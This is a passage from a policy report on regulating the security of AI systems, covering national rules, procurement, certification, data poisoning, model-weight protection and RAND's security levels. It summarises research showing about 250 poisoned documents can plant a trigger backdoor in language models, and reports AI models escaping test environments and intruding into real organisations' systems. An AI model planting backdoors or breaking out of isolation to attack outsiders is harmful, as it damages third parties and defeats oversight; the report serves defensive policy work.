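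### Australia and China

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory safety and security protections for frontier AI, and propose a new regulator to enforce them. It acted after an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare statistics portal in June. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to:

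- keep security controls in place from development through to deployment
- find the serious risks that their models pose, and manage them
- let independent evaluators test the models
- tell the government quickly when an incident occurs
- keep and publish frameworks for safety and security
- adapt when standards and rules change with the technology.

Australia's planned requirements would have developers publish frameworks, as California does, and would also impose a direct duty to maintain security controls. They cover development as well as release. How demanding they will be depends on legislation that has not been published. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that the government was still writing it. The announcement described frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, with no threshold for compute,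 revenue or capability, and gave no starting date.

The new protections will form part of Australia's national AI standards. In August, Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) described plans for an Office of AI in the prime minister's department to coordinate the design of those standards. Each of the six duties reflects advice that a parliamentary committee sent to the prime minister on 12 October. The committee's full report is due by 30 November. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, presented independent assessment as a way to strengthen security while still allowing innovation.

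In a joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the ministers say the rules will apply to all frontier AI companies "that wish to operate in Australia". This gives the government leverage over American companies, because it can make access to Australian customers conditional on compliance. But a developer with no business in Australia could cause an incident like the Medicare one, which happened while OpenAI was training a model. On a literal reading of the statement, the new duties would not bind that developer.

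China has required some AI companies to obtain official clearance since August 2023. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, a company that offers the public a service capable of shaping public opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they place few requirements on unreleased models.

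English-speaking readers may also misunderstand the term "security assessment", because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and much of the assessment concerns content. The accompanying national standard lists 31 risks, mostly about what a service might produce, such as calls to overthrow the state, discriminatory remarks or text that infringes copyright. Companies must check samples of their training data and test the service's answers for such material. Checking data sources may also help against poisoning by revealing tampering. But the process does not resemble RAND's scale for protecting weights from theft, and a chatbot could pass the content tests even if its weights were on a badly protected server. China regulates server security mainly through its general cybersecurity law.

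### Conditions for selling to government

Governments can also impose requirements as customers. This can be quicker than passing a general law, but it binds only companies that choose to sell to them. RAND's proposed SecureAI scheme would impose requirements on developers that supply models to American federal agencies. The White House budget office would issue a policy, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would add a contract clause requiring authorisation. An expanded version of FedRAMP, the government's existing programme for approving cloud services, would run the scheme.

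Under SecureAI, the required security would depend on how the agency uses the model. A model that handles personal or financial data would need protection equivalent to SL1 to SL3. A model that handles law enforcement or critical infrastructure data would need SL4, and one used for secret intelligence or military decisions would need SL5.

SecureAI's top requirement is therefore stricter than SAFE-AI's, but Mitch and colleagues rate SecureAI as providing less security overall because a developer could decline government work or seek only the lowest authorisation. The study also says some of the hardware needed for SL5 requires further research, so at first the government might have no developer it could authorise for its most sensitive work.

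Under FedRAMP, a cloud company must meet security requirements before federal agencies can use its service, and agencies reach models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude through approved clouds. The RAND researchers noticed that a developer can supply the government without applying the full set of controls to the internal systems on which it builds the model. The agency's own data may be well protected, but an intruder in the developer's laboratory could still poison the model before it reaches the approved cloud. A purchaser who cares about the model's integrity therefore has to ask about security where the model was built as well as where it runs.

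Two sections of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, address AI security. Section 1512 directs the Department of Defense to adopt a policy for securing the AI systems it uses. Section 1513 directs it to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for its AI suppliers, covering risks such as theft, tampering and insider threats, and to add the framework to its purchasing rules. Both sections instruct the department, so a developer takes on a duty only when it signs a contract containing the requirements, as with the existing defence clause on cybersecurity.

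Contract rules could still spread beyond government work. A company that has built a secure development environment for the Pentagon may find it cheaper to train all its models there than to run a second, less secure one. Or it could build a small separate environment for defence customers and leave everything else unchanged. The rules will improve general security much more if companies choose the first option, which is more likely when the same model serves defence and other customers.

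### Industry certification

FASSO, the third of RAND's models, would be a consortium of frontier developers. Its committees would write standards, accredit auditors, decide on certificates and settle disputes. Government representatives would attend but not vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its decisions. A public register would list certified AI models.

The researchers think developers might follow such rules more willingly because they helped write them. Government rules can encourage a "checklist mentality", in which a company does the minimum needed to pass, and officials may lack the expertise to keep up with the technology. But a consortium that needs members has a reason to keep its standards easy, and companies that fear losing ground to foreign rivals may not join. Some electricity companies likewise did not fully follow NERC's measures when those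 measures were voluntary.

Nothing like FASSO exists yet. Two industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI, promote good practice, and the RAND researchers thought either could become a starting point. Companies can also buy more general assessments. For example, an accredited body can certify that a company's management of AI meets the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and an accountant can issue a SOC 2 report on its security controls.

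These certificates help business customers who cannot inspect a supplier themselves. They become compulsory in practice if enough customers refuse to buy without them. But ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with how an organisation runs its AI activities, and a certificate under it does not mean the company could stop a foreign state from stealing its model weights.

### Voluntary cooperation

The fourth route is voluntary for developers. Mitch and colleagues propose a version in which the government would help developers with things they cannot easily obtain alone, such as classified warnings about hackers, break-in tests by the National Security Agency and background checks on employees. It would also work with them on missing standards. The researchers compared 126 security measures from RAND's earlier work on model weights with existing standards and found several that no standard covered, including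 limits on how quickly data can leave a system. A regulator would need precise definitions of such measures before making them mandatory, so this cooperation could also help prepare for a statute.

The United States has mostly taken this route at federal level. Tam mentions two voluntary measures, a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord was not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

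An external auditor and a board committee would give someone inside or close to the company the job of asking difficult questions, which a general promise to be careful would not. But a signatory could abandon the accord without breaking any law, and the accord does not bind developers that never signed. The British code and the American agencies' incident practices have the same limitations.

### Where the thresholds fall

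Comiter's 2019 proposal would have covered only government and high-risk private uses of AI, which is close to the EU's treatment of high-risk systems. Basing requirements on use suited a time when people mostly worried about particular applications, such as a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. It works less well for a general-purpose model whose weights can be stolen, because the thief decides how to use the model. A company might sell its model only as a writing assistant, a low-risk use under Comiter's scheme, and have it stolen by somebody who wants help attacking power stations.

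Later laws have therefore added other thresholds:

| Rule | What brings a developer within it | When it applies | What it demands on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Since August 2025 | "Adequate" protection |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's use, or its role in a product | From December 2027 or August 2028 | An appropriate level of cybersecurity |
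| California's SB 53, framework duty | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue | Since January 2026 | A published framework, which the developer must follow |
| China's Interim Measures | A public service that could influence opinion | Since August 2023 | An assessment, much of it about content, and a filing |
| Australia's plan | Being a frontier AI company, not yet defined | No date yet | Security controls at all stages |
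| US defence purchasing | A contract that contains the requirement | From the date of the contract | Whatever the contract specifies |

Compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. But the amount of calculation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss some dangerous models. Ordinary products may also cross the threshold as computers become cheaper.

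A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. This makes sense for paperwork but less sense for preventing theft, because stolen weights are equally dangerous whatever the developer's revenue. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models and still not count as large in California. A threshold based on capability would be closest to what regulators care about, but nobody knows a model's capability for certain until someone has tested it. The EU's combination of compute and capability is a reasonable compromise, because compute triggers the duty early and evidence about capability can remove it or extend it to other models.

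Suppose a start-up in Lyon with annual revenue of $200 million trains a general-purpose model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 and sells it in Europe and America. The model is above the EU's threshold, so the company must protect it adequately unless it can persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. California's SB 53 does not apply, because its threshold is ten times the EU's.

In 2028 the company uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to European employers. The tool is a high-risk system because of its use, regardless of the underlying model's size. The company now has two sets of security duties in Europe, one for the model and one for the tool.

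Later that year the company trains the model further, bringing its total to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company is now a frontier developer under California law and has to publish some information about the model and report serious incidents, but its revenue is still too low for it to have to publish and follow a security framework. If sales of the new version raised its 2029 revenue to $600 million, the framework duty would start in 2030. That could be two years after the company finished training the weights, which were worth stealing as soon as they existed.

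## Requirements at the planning stage

A developer has already decided what to build and which data to use by the time it crosses a compute or revenue threshold. A regulator can step in earlier by requiring the developer to show that AI suits the task, work out who might attack the system and how, and check where the data will come from.

### Whether to use AI at all

Comiter proposed an "AI suitability test", in which a company answers five questions before it commits to a system:

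- Value: what economic and social benefit will the system bring?
- Ease of attack: how easily could an adversary attack it?
- Damage: how likely is an attack, and what harm would it do?
- Opportunity cost: what would people lose if the company did not build the system?
- Alternatives: could a method without AI do a similar job at a similar cost?

Value and opportunity cost overlap, because people who go without a system lose its benefits. One way to separate them is to measure the opportunity cost against the best alternative. If AI would prevent £10 million a year in fraud losses at a bank and ordinary software would prevent £9 million, giving up the AI costs the bank £1 million a year.

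The company then weighs the answers and decides how much AI to use. It may let the system act alone, use it under human supervision or not use it at all. Comiter gave no formula for weighing the answers, but he suggested that companies look at how the American road-safety regulator analyses costs.

He applied the test to a social network that wants AI to filter out extremist posts. The filter is valuable but open to attack. In his view, a successful attack would at worst make the filter useless, leaving the network no worse off than without one. There may also be no other way to handle the volume of posts. The filter therefore passes the test, but the network may still need staff to review samples of posts by hand, and to review more of them after an attack.

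Comiter slightly underestimates the possible damage. A social network that trusts its filter may dismiss its moderators. If the filter then failed, the network would have less protection than it had before using one. An attacker could also poison the filter so that it deletes lawful posts. The filter probably still passes, but these risks make the human checks more important.

His other example is a military system that identifies an enemy's aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if the air force collects the data itself, encrypts it perfectly and detects every intruder, the enemy can build a similar data set from its own aircraft and use it to design an attack. Comiter concluded that AI may be a poor choice for such an application.

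He did not apply the other four questions to the classifier, and they could change the result. If the only alternative is an officer who works more slowly and makes more mistakes, the air force might reasonably let the software suggest an identification for the officer to confirm. A system that fires missiles on the classifier's output alone would be much harder to justify.

Comiter also wanted companies and regulators to test systems already in use, but a negative result is harder to act on at that point. Customers rely on the service, and the employees who used to do the work may have left. Reducing the use of AI may then be more practical than removing it. For example, a bank could keep software that flags suspicious payments but have an employee decide which ones to block.

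Under this proposal, regulators would mainly give companies guidelines and advice. In fields that need closer oversight, they would write specific tests and decide how to measure the results. For instance, a road-safety agency might specify which kinds of altered stop sign a self-driving car must recognise. When deciding how to treat a company after an attack, regulators would also consider whether it had tested its system in good faith.

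The test doesn't work as well for general-purpose models. Their developers don't know every task customers will use the models for, so they can't estimate the damage from an attack or compare the model with a single alternative. They can still check whether they could protect the weights after training by comparing their defences with the security level the planned model would need. A developer whose defences fall short can postpone the training run.

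### Threat modelling

A company usually starts threat modelling once it has a system in mind. Imagine an insurer that plans to use AI to estimate repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. Its staff could work through five steps:

1. Assets. They list what needs protection, such as customers' photographs, the model and the system that pays claims.
2. Attackers. They consider who might want to interfere. Dishonest customers want larger payments, garages want more expensive repairs, and a competitor might want the model.
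3. Paths. They work out how each attacker could succeed. A customer could edit a photograph to mislead the model. A garage could submit hundreds of inflated bills, knowing that the insurer will later train the model on them.
4. Consequences. They estimate the harm. One edited photograph may cost the insurer £800, while a poisoned model could overpay thousands of claims before anyone noticed.
5. Controls. They choose defences for the most serious risks. The insurer could limit automatic payments to £1,000 and train the model only on bills that an assessor has checked.

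The insurer uses the suitability test to decide whether to use AI here at all, and threat modelling to decide how to protect the system if it does. If it concludes that its human assessors already work quickly enough, it doesn't need the controls. But it cannot answer the test's questions about ease of attack and damage without at least a rough threat model, so it makes sense to draft one first, decide whether to go ahead, and then work out the details.

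A threat model can also omit harm to people outside the company. The UK government's Code lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls, so an insurer might accept a risk that falls mainly on its customers. NCSC and CISA advise companies to also consider the effects on users, other organisations and wider society. Their approach is a better basis for a legal duty, because companies have less reason to worry about other people's losses than about their own.

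### What current rules require

The UK Code comes fairly close to a suitability test. "As part of deciding whether to create an AI system", a developer or operator must assess and document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and its plans for reducing them. The Code does not tell companies to compare AI with other methods or to abandon a project if the risks are too high. NCSC and CISA go further on alternatives by expecting a company to be confident that AI is the most appropriate way to do the job.

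The Code also covers threat modelling. Developers and operators "shall analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems", and the analysis should include poisoning and attempts to discover whose records were in the training data. Developers must also manage the risks of unneeded functions, such as image reading in a text-only system. The Code, the matching ETSI standard, and the NCSC and CISA guidelines are all voluntary.

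The EU's AI Act contains a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, which reproduces the current text, a provider must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life. It has to:

- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- estimate the risks from the system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse"
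- consider further risks that appear in data collected after the sale
- adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

The provider must first try to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and gives operators information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Before selling the system or putting it into service, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result.

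This duty can stop a project, because a provider that cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level is not allowed to sell the system. But Article 9 does not require the provider to consider whether a simpler method would work. It also covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Read literally, this excludes a weakness that nobody can reduce, although such a weakness would be a good reason not to build the system.

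It is less clear how far Article 9 covers deliberate attacks. *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, interprets the article as including use by a malicious actor. This makes sense for somebody who misuses a recruitment tool, but a person who puts tape on a stop sign to fool a self-driving car isn't using the car's software in any ordinary sense. The Act deals with such attacks more directly in its cybersecurity provision, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter how they behave, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. A company that analyses the risks under both articles together will avoid most of this uncertainty.

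The amended timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* postpones these duties, along with the other rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 or later. The risk assessments in the American agencies' October 2026 practices remain voluntary.

### Reviewing the data

Comiter also wanted companies to examine how they collect and share data. For each data set, they would ask whether an adversary could have altered it, whether the adversary knew it was being collected, how staff prepared it, and what errors or gaps it contains.

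In the aircraft example, the enemy could change how its planes appear on radar whenever it suspected someone was recording them. A contractor who labels the recordings could steal them or swap the labels. The recordings might also include only peacetime flights, which would make the classifier unreliable in a war. Each problem needs a different response, such as removing suspicious recordings, having someone else repeat the labelling, or collecting more examples.

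The AI Act covers part of this review. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to manage where their data comes from, how it is prepared and any important gaps in it. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", but the article does not address deliberate tampering. Article 15 covers this threat by requiring measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". A provider that read only Article 10 could therefore check its data carefully for mistakes and bias without looking for sabotage.

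Sharing data creates a different risk, because attackers can use a leaked data set to practice their attacks. Comiter therefore recommended that companies keep data for critical applications private by default, document any exceptions, forbid informal sharing and use encryption that ties access to particular people and programs. These measures would make a leaked copy easier to trace.

These limits may lead two agencies to pay for the same work twice, and military data sets are expensive to collect and prepare. In 2019, American government policy encouraged agencies to share data. Secrecy also achieves little when others can collect the same data, as with data on the enemy's own aircraft or pages on the public web. A regulator should therefore limit sharing mainly where the data is both sensitive and difficult to recreate.

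### How little poisoned data is enough

Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a language model's training data to poison it, which suggested that larger models were safer because they are trained on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

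The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained models of each size on an amount of data proportional to the number of parameters, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each contained the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, and then to produce gibberish.

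The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier work had assumed 0.1%, which would have meant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained existing models further. In one experiment, they taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

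This doesn't prove that an outsider could plant a lasting backdoor in a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors introduced in the first stage of training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They also studied only a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more poisoned documents. The result is still strong evidence that the risk shouldn't be judged by the percentage of bad data.

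This also makes it harder to write a rule requiring companies to "validate" their data. Suppose a developer has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. An inspector who reads 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned document. To have a 95% chance, the inspector would need to read about three million, and would also have to recognise the poison, which is easy if it is gibberish but may not be if it is a plausible article containing a trigger. A rule that allowed errors in 0.001% of documents would permit 2,600 bad ones, more than ten times as many as the attack needed.

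For data from the public web, a regulator could instead require developers to record each source, give more attention to sites that strangers can edit, screen documents automatically and test the finished model for backdoors. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have one advantage, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. When a company adapts a model using a few thousand examples, it can reasonably check every one.

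### When developers judge their own projects

Under most of these rules, a company assesses a project it already wants to build. The managers who estimate the project's value may earn bonuses from it, and no one can prove them wrong if they call an attack unlikely. Comiter accepted that value is subjective, but wanted companies to be able to justify their estimates in an audit or outside review.

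If a company puts its decision in writing, an auditor can see whether it finished the assessment before it started building, whether it considered a serious alternative and whether it ignored a warning from its own engineers. The UK Code supports such checks by requiring developers to keep an audit trail. After an attack, the company would also find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger if its own threat model had described it.

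But a company could treat these documents as a formality, copying suitable phrases from published guidance into a long assessment that had no influence on its decision. *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, by Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a large gap between advice on AI and what organisations do, and warns that general guidance often fits particular uses badly. Earlier research at the Center found 7,741 recommendations in 52 guidance documents and reduced them to 258.

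Tests written for particular fields would leave less room for this, because companies could not choose their own measures of success. The timing of audits also matters, because an auditor who arrives two years after launch may find a poor assessment when the company already has customers and a strong reason to defend its choice. For the most dangerous uses, a regulator could require the company to submit its decision before building the system, and have someone outside the project review it. This would delay some harmless projects, so it would be excessive for a shop's product recommendations but reasonable for software that controls a power station.

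## Hardening of data, models and infrastructure

Once a company decides to build an AI system, it has to harden the data, model and machines it will use, which means making them more difficult to attack. Comiter argued in 2019 that companies treated data and models as "soft" assets, and he wanted compliance programmes to change this.

Developers have become more careful since then, but not consistently. A co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, which works on defences against the strongest attackers, said in the May 2025 talk *Security* that AI researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) reports that Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public in March 2026, and five days later accidentally released source code for its programming tool Claude Code in a routine update.

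### Data

Requirements to harden data usually start with encryption and access control. The company encrypts data in storage and in transit, and gives each employee and program only the access their work requires. Reading and changing data need separate permissions. For example, a contractor who labels pictures needs to see them but not to replace them.

The company can also check whether anyone has altered its data. When it approves a data set, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and stores the hash separately from the data. Before training, it computes the hash again and compares the two. This reveals tampering after approval, but not poisoning that happened before it.

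The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes quarantining data from outside the company. The data would wait in a staging area, physically separate from the company's internal systems, until automated screening had cleared it. Staff would review at least a sample of what the screening flagged. The rule would cover everything a model might read, including prompts, program code and configuration files. The draft acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably detect malicious content disguised by a skilled attacker, so the quarantine would mostly stop cruder attacks.

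### Weights and the machines that hold them

Model weights have one security advantage over most secrets, which is their size. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and a thief will find it hard to copy them unnoticed.

The first step in protecting model weights is to keep few copies of them. If a company keeps one copy on a guarded server and 40 on laptops, a thief only needs to break into the worst-protected laptop. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts, calls centralising the copies on a few monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls.

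The next step is to limit what people can do with those copies. Most researchers need only to run the model, so a company can give them an interface that accepts a question and returns an answer but has no command for copying the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with authorised access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A good interface makes this disagreement less important, because more people can use the model without being able to copy its weights.

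A company can also limit how quickly data leaves its machines. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. If the hardware allowed only one megabyte per second to leave, the same theft would take almost 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A typical chatbot answer is a few kilobytes, so the company could still send out hundreds every second. RAND's experts were divided on this measure too. Some considered it extremely useful, and others said it was ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. The calculation supports the first view for systems that send out only text, but the limit would slow daily work at a laboratory that moves large files between data centres.

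Encryption normally protects weights only in storage and in transit, because a computer has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing helps protect them during use. The chip sends a signed report of its identity and the software it is running to a key server, which releases the decryption key only if the report passes its checks. The chip then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although it was not ready for production in 2024.

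Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in a separate processor, and manufacturers of commercial chips do not promise protection against physical attacks. An attacker might also combine permitted operations to extract data that no single one would reveal. Developers can't fix these problems with a software update, because chip makers take years to design new security features.

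Security standards for AI data centres are also recent. IAPS, a think tank, found none written specifically for them. In July 2026 NIST published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which covers the threats they face and gaps in their security. ETSI has issued requirements for AI computing platforms, which include separating customers who share the same chips, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. Rules for ordinary data centres may not transfer well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warned that monitoring tools that work in an office network may be unable to keep up with the volume of data AI machines exchange.

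### Suppliers and staff

An attacker who can't break into a developer may try its suppliers instead. At RAND's lower security levels, a company considers whether software has a good reputation before using it. At higher levels, it keeps an inventory of all its software and expects suppliers to be as secure as it is. RAND also includes air conditioners in its list of what to monitor, because a maintenance contractor may have a key to the server room and a cooling system may have a network connection.

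Employees are a more delicate problem because a company has to trust some of them. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting. Everyone would undergo basic checks, and people with the most sensitive access would also be interviewed, along with their references. At least two authorised people would have to be present in the most sensitive rooms at all times.

These measures make it harder for one dishonest employee to act alone, but a private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. The draft leaves open whether a company could reach the highest level without government help. Intensive monitoring also intrudes on employees' privacy, so a regulator that requires it should restrict it to the few people who can access the weights or the keys that protect them, which is another reason to keep that group small.

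### Isolated test environments

Developers test dangerous abilities in isolated environments, where a model can attack fictional companies without affecting real ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that this isolation was missing in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, and that its models reached the internet and entered the real systems of three organisations.

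The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't look for them until July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. According to Anthropic, checking every possible path to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the misunderstanding with its testing partner sooner.

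Six runs out of 141,006 is a tiny proportion, but one was enough to harm an outsider. Anthropic had kept the test machines separate from its own sensitive systems and customer data, so the isolation protected Anthropic but not everyone else. This supports the economic argument for regulation, although three incidents at one company can't show how common the problem is.

The instructions described an offline simulation, which may have made matters worse because the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The newest model stopped once it identified its target as real, but an older one continued. Instructions to a model are therefore a poor substitute for physically disconnecting the test environment from outside networks.

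A rule on isolation could require the company to block all outside connections by default and, before each series of tests, to have someone who did not build the environment try to break out of it. When a company hires a testing partner, the contract should name the organisation responsible for this check. Anthropic and its partner could each have found the open connection, and neither did. This check would probably have caught it, but it might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. Protecting against unknown flaws requires several barriers and live monitoring.

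### Models on devices that others own

A company that puts a model in a phone, car or drone loses physical control of it. The owner or a thief can take the device apart at leisure. Encryption protects the weights while the device is off, but the device needs the key to run the model. A tamper-resistant chip makes the key harder to extract, though a state with a well-equipped laboratory may still succeed.

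Suppose an army uses the same image classifier in 500 drones and in its air-defence system. An enemy who recovers one crashed drone can copy the classifier and search for inputs that fool it, and these will probably also work against the other drones and the air-defence system. The army could reduce the damage by using a different model for air defence and having a replacement ready for the drones. It could also keep the model on a remote server, but then a drone that lost its connection could not classify what its camera sees.

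Hardening requirements for such devices should therefore assume that an adversary will eventually obtain a copy of the model. The developer can still choose a less valuable model for the device and avoid storing secrets on it. Similar advice applies when a customer runs a developer's model in its own data centre, although the developer can contractually require the customer to guard the building.

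### RAND's five security levels

Few organisations need all of these measures. RAND's scale helps a company choose which ones it needs based on who might attack it. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined a security level for each class.

| Level | Attacker that the system should withstand | Examples of added measures |
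|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme |
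| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of security also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a stronger attacker is more likely to know of flaws the defenders haven't found. A company also has to defend every route of attack. Excellent software doesn't help if a cleaner can plug in a device such as the $180 USB cable RAND mentions, which gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

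The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued about details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer that follows the whole SL4 list therefore meets many experts' expectations, but nobody has shown that it would withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

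RAND also said its lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. They cover only the theft of weights, so a developer could reach SL4 and still train its model on poisoned data. They also leave out the research ideas behind a model, which an employee can pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a separate five-level scale for those ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them.

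### What levels developers have reached

Anthropic has probably published more on this subject than any other developer, and it uses its own scale. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger security for weights with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. This "ASL-3" standard was meant to provide high protection against most attackers who might try to steal weights. Anthropic's scale differs from RAND's, although the aim of ASL-3 sounds close to that of RAND's SL3. The announcement is Anthropic's own account of its security.

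Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new version requires protection against insiders and recommends RAND's SL4 to the industry. The recommendation does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4.

No frontier developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its level on RAND's scale. In the May 2025 talk, the co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said this information was "not publicly stated anywhere". The laptops she mentioned suggest that some developers did not then meet even SL2, which allows weights only on servers. Developers have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since admitting to SL2 could encourage criminals to attack. They could still give the assessment to a regulator in confidence.

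### What SL5 would take

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants American developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group says that current best practice falls short and that, unless something changes, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The group includes security engineers from frontier developers, so it knows current practice well, but it also has an interest in presenting the problem as urgent.

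Its draft standard, published in March 2026 by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer would do its research on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, it would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and signed programs could run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if every other defence failed. The walls would block radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing.

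This would stop researchers from writing and running code interactively next to the weights, as many do now. Experiments by AI models would run in confined environments outside the enclaves. Large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. The draft lists this as an open question, along with how to vet staff and detect malicious data.

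Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The Task Force hopes that developers who have prepared them could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. A government that expects to need SL5 in 2029 would therefore have to require some of the construction well before then, probably without knowing whether the rest will work.

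### Three ways to write the duty

Legislators can require hardening by specifying the result to achieve, the attacker to withstand or the measures to take. Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to copy a model's weights to her laptop to investigate a fault over the weekend.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The article does not mention laptops or limit how many people can read a model's weights. If an engineer copied the weights to a laptop, the company would have to show that its precautions suited the risk. It might argue that an employee with permission is not an unauthorised third party and that copying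 a file does not alter the system. A regulator could reply that the laptop makes a later theft easier. Both arguments are plausible, so Article 15 does not settle whether the engineer may make the copy.

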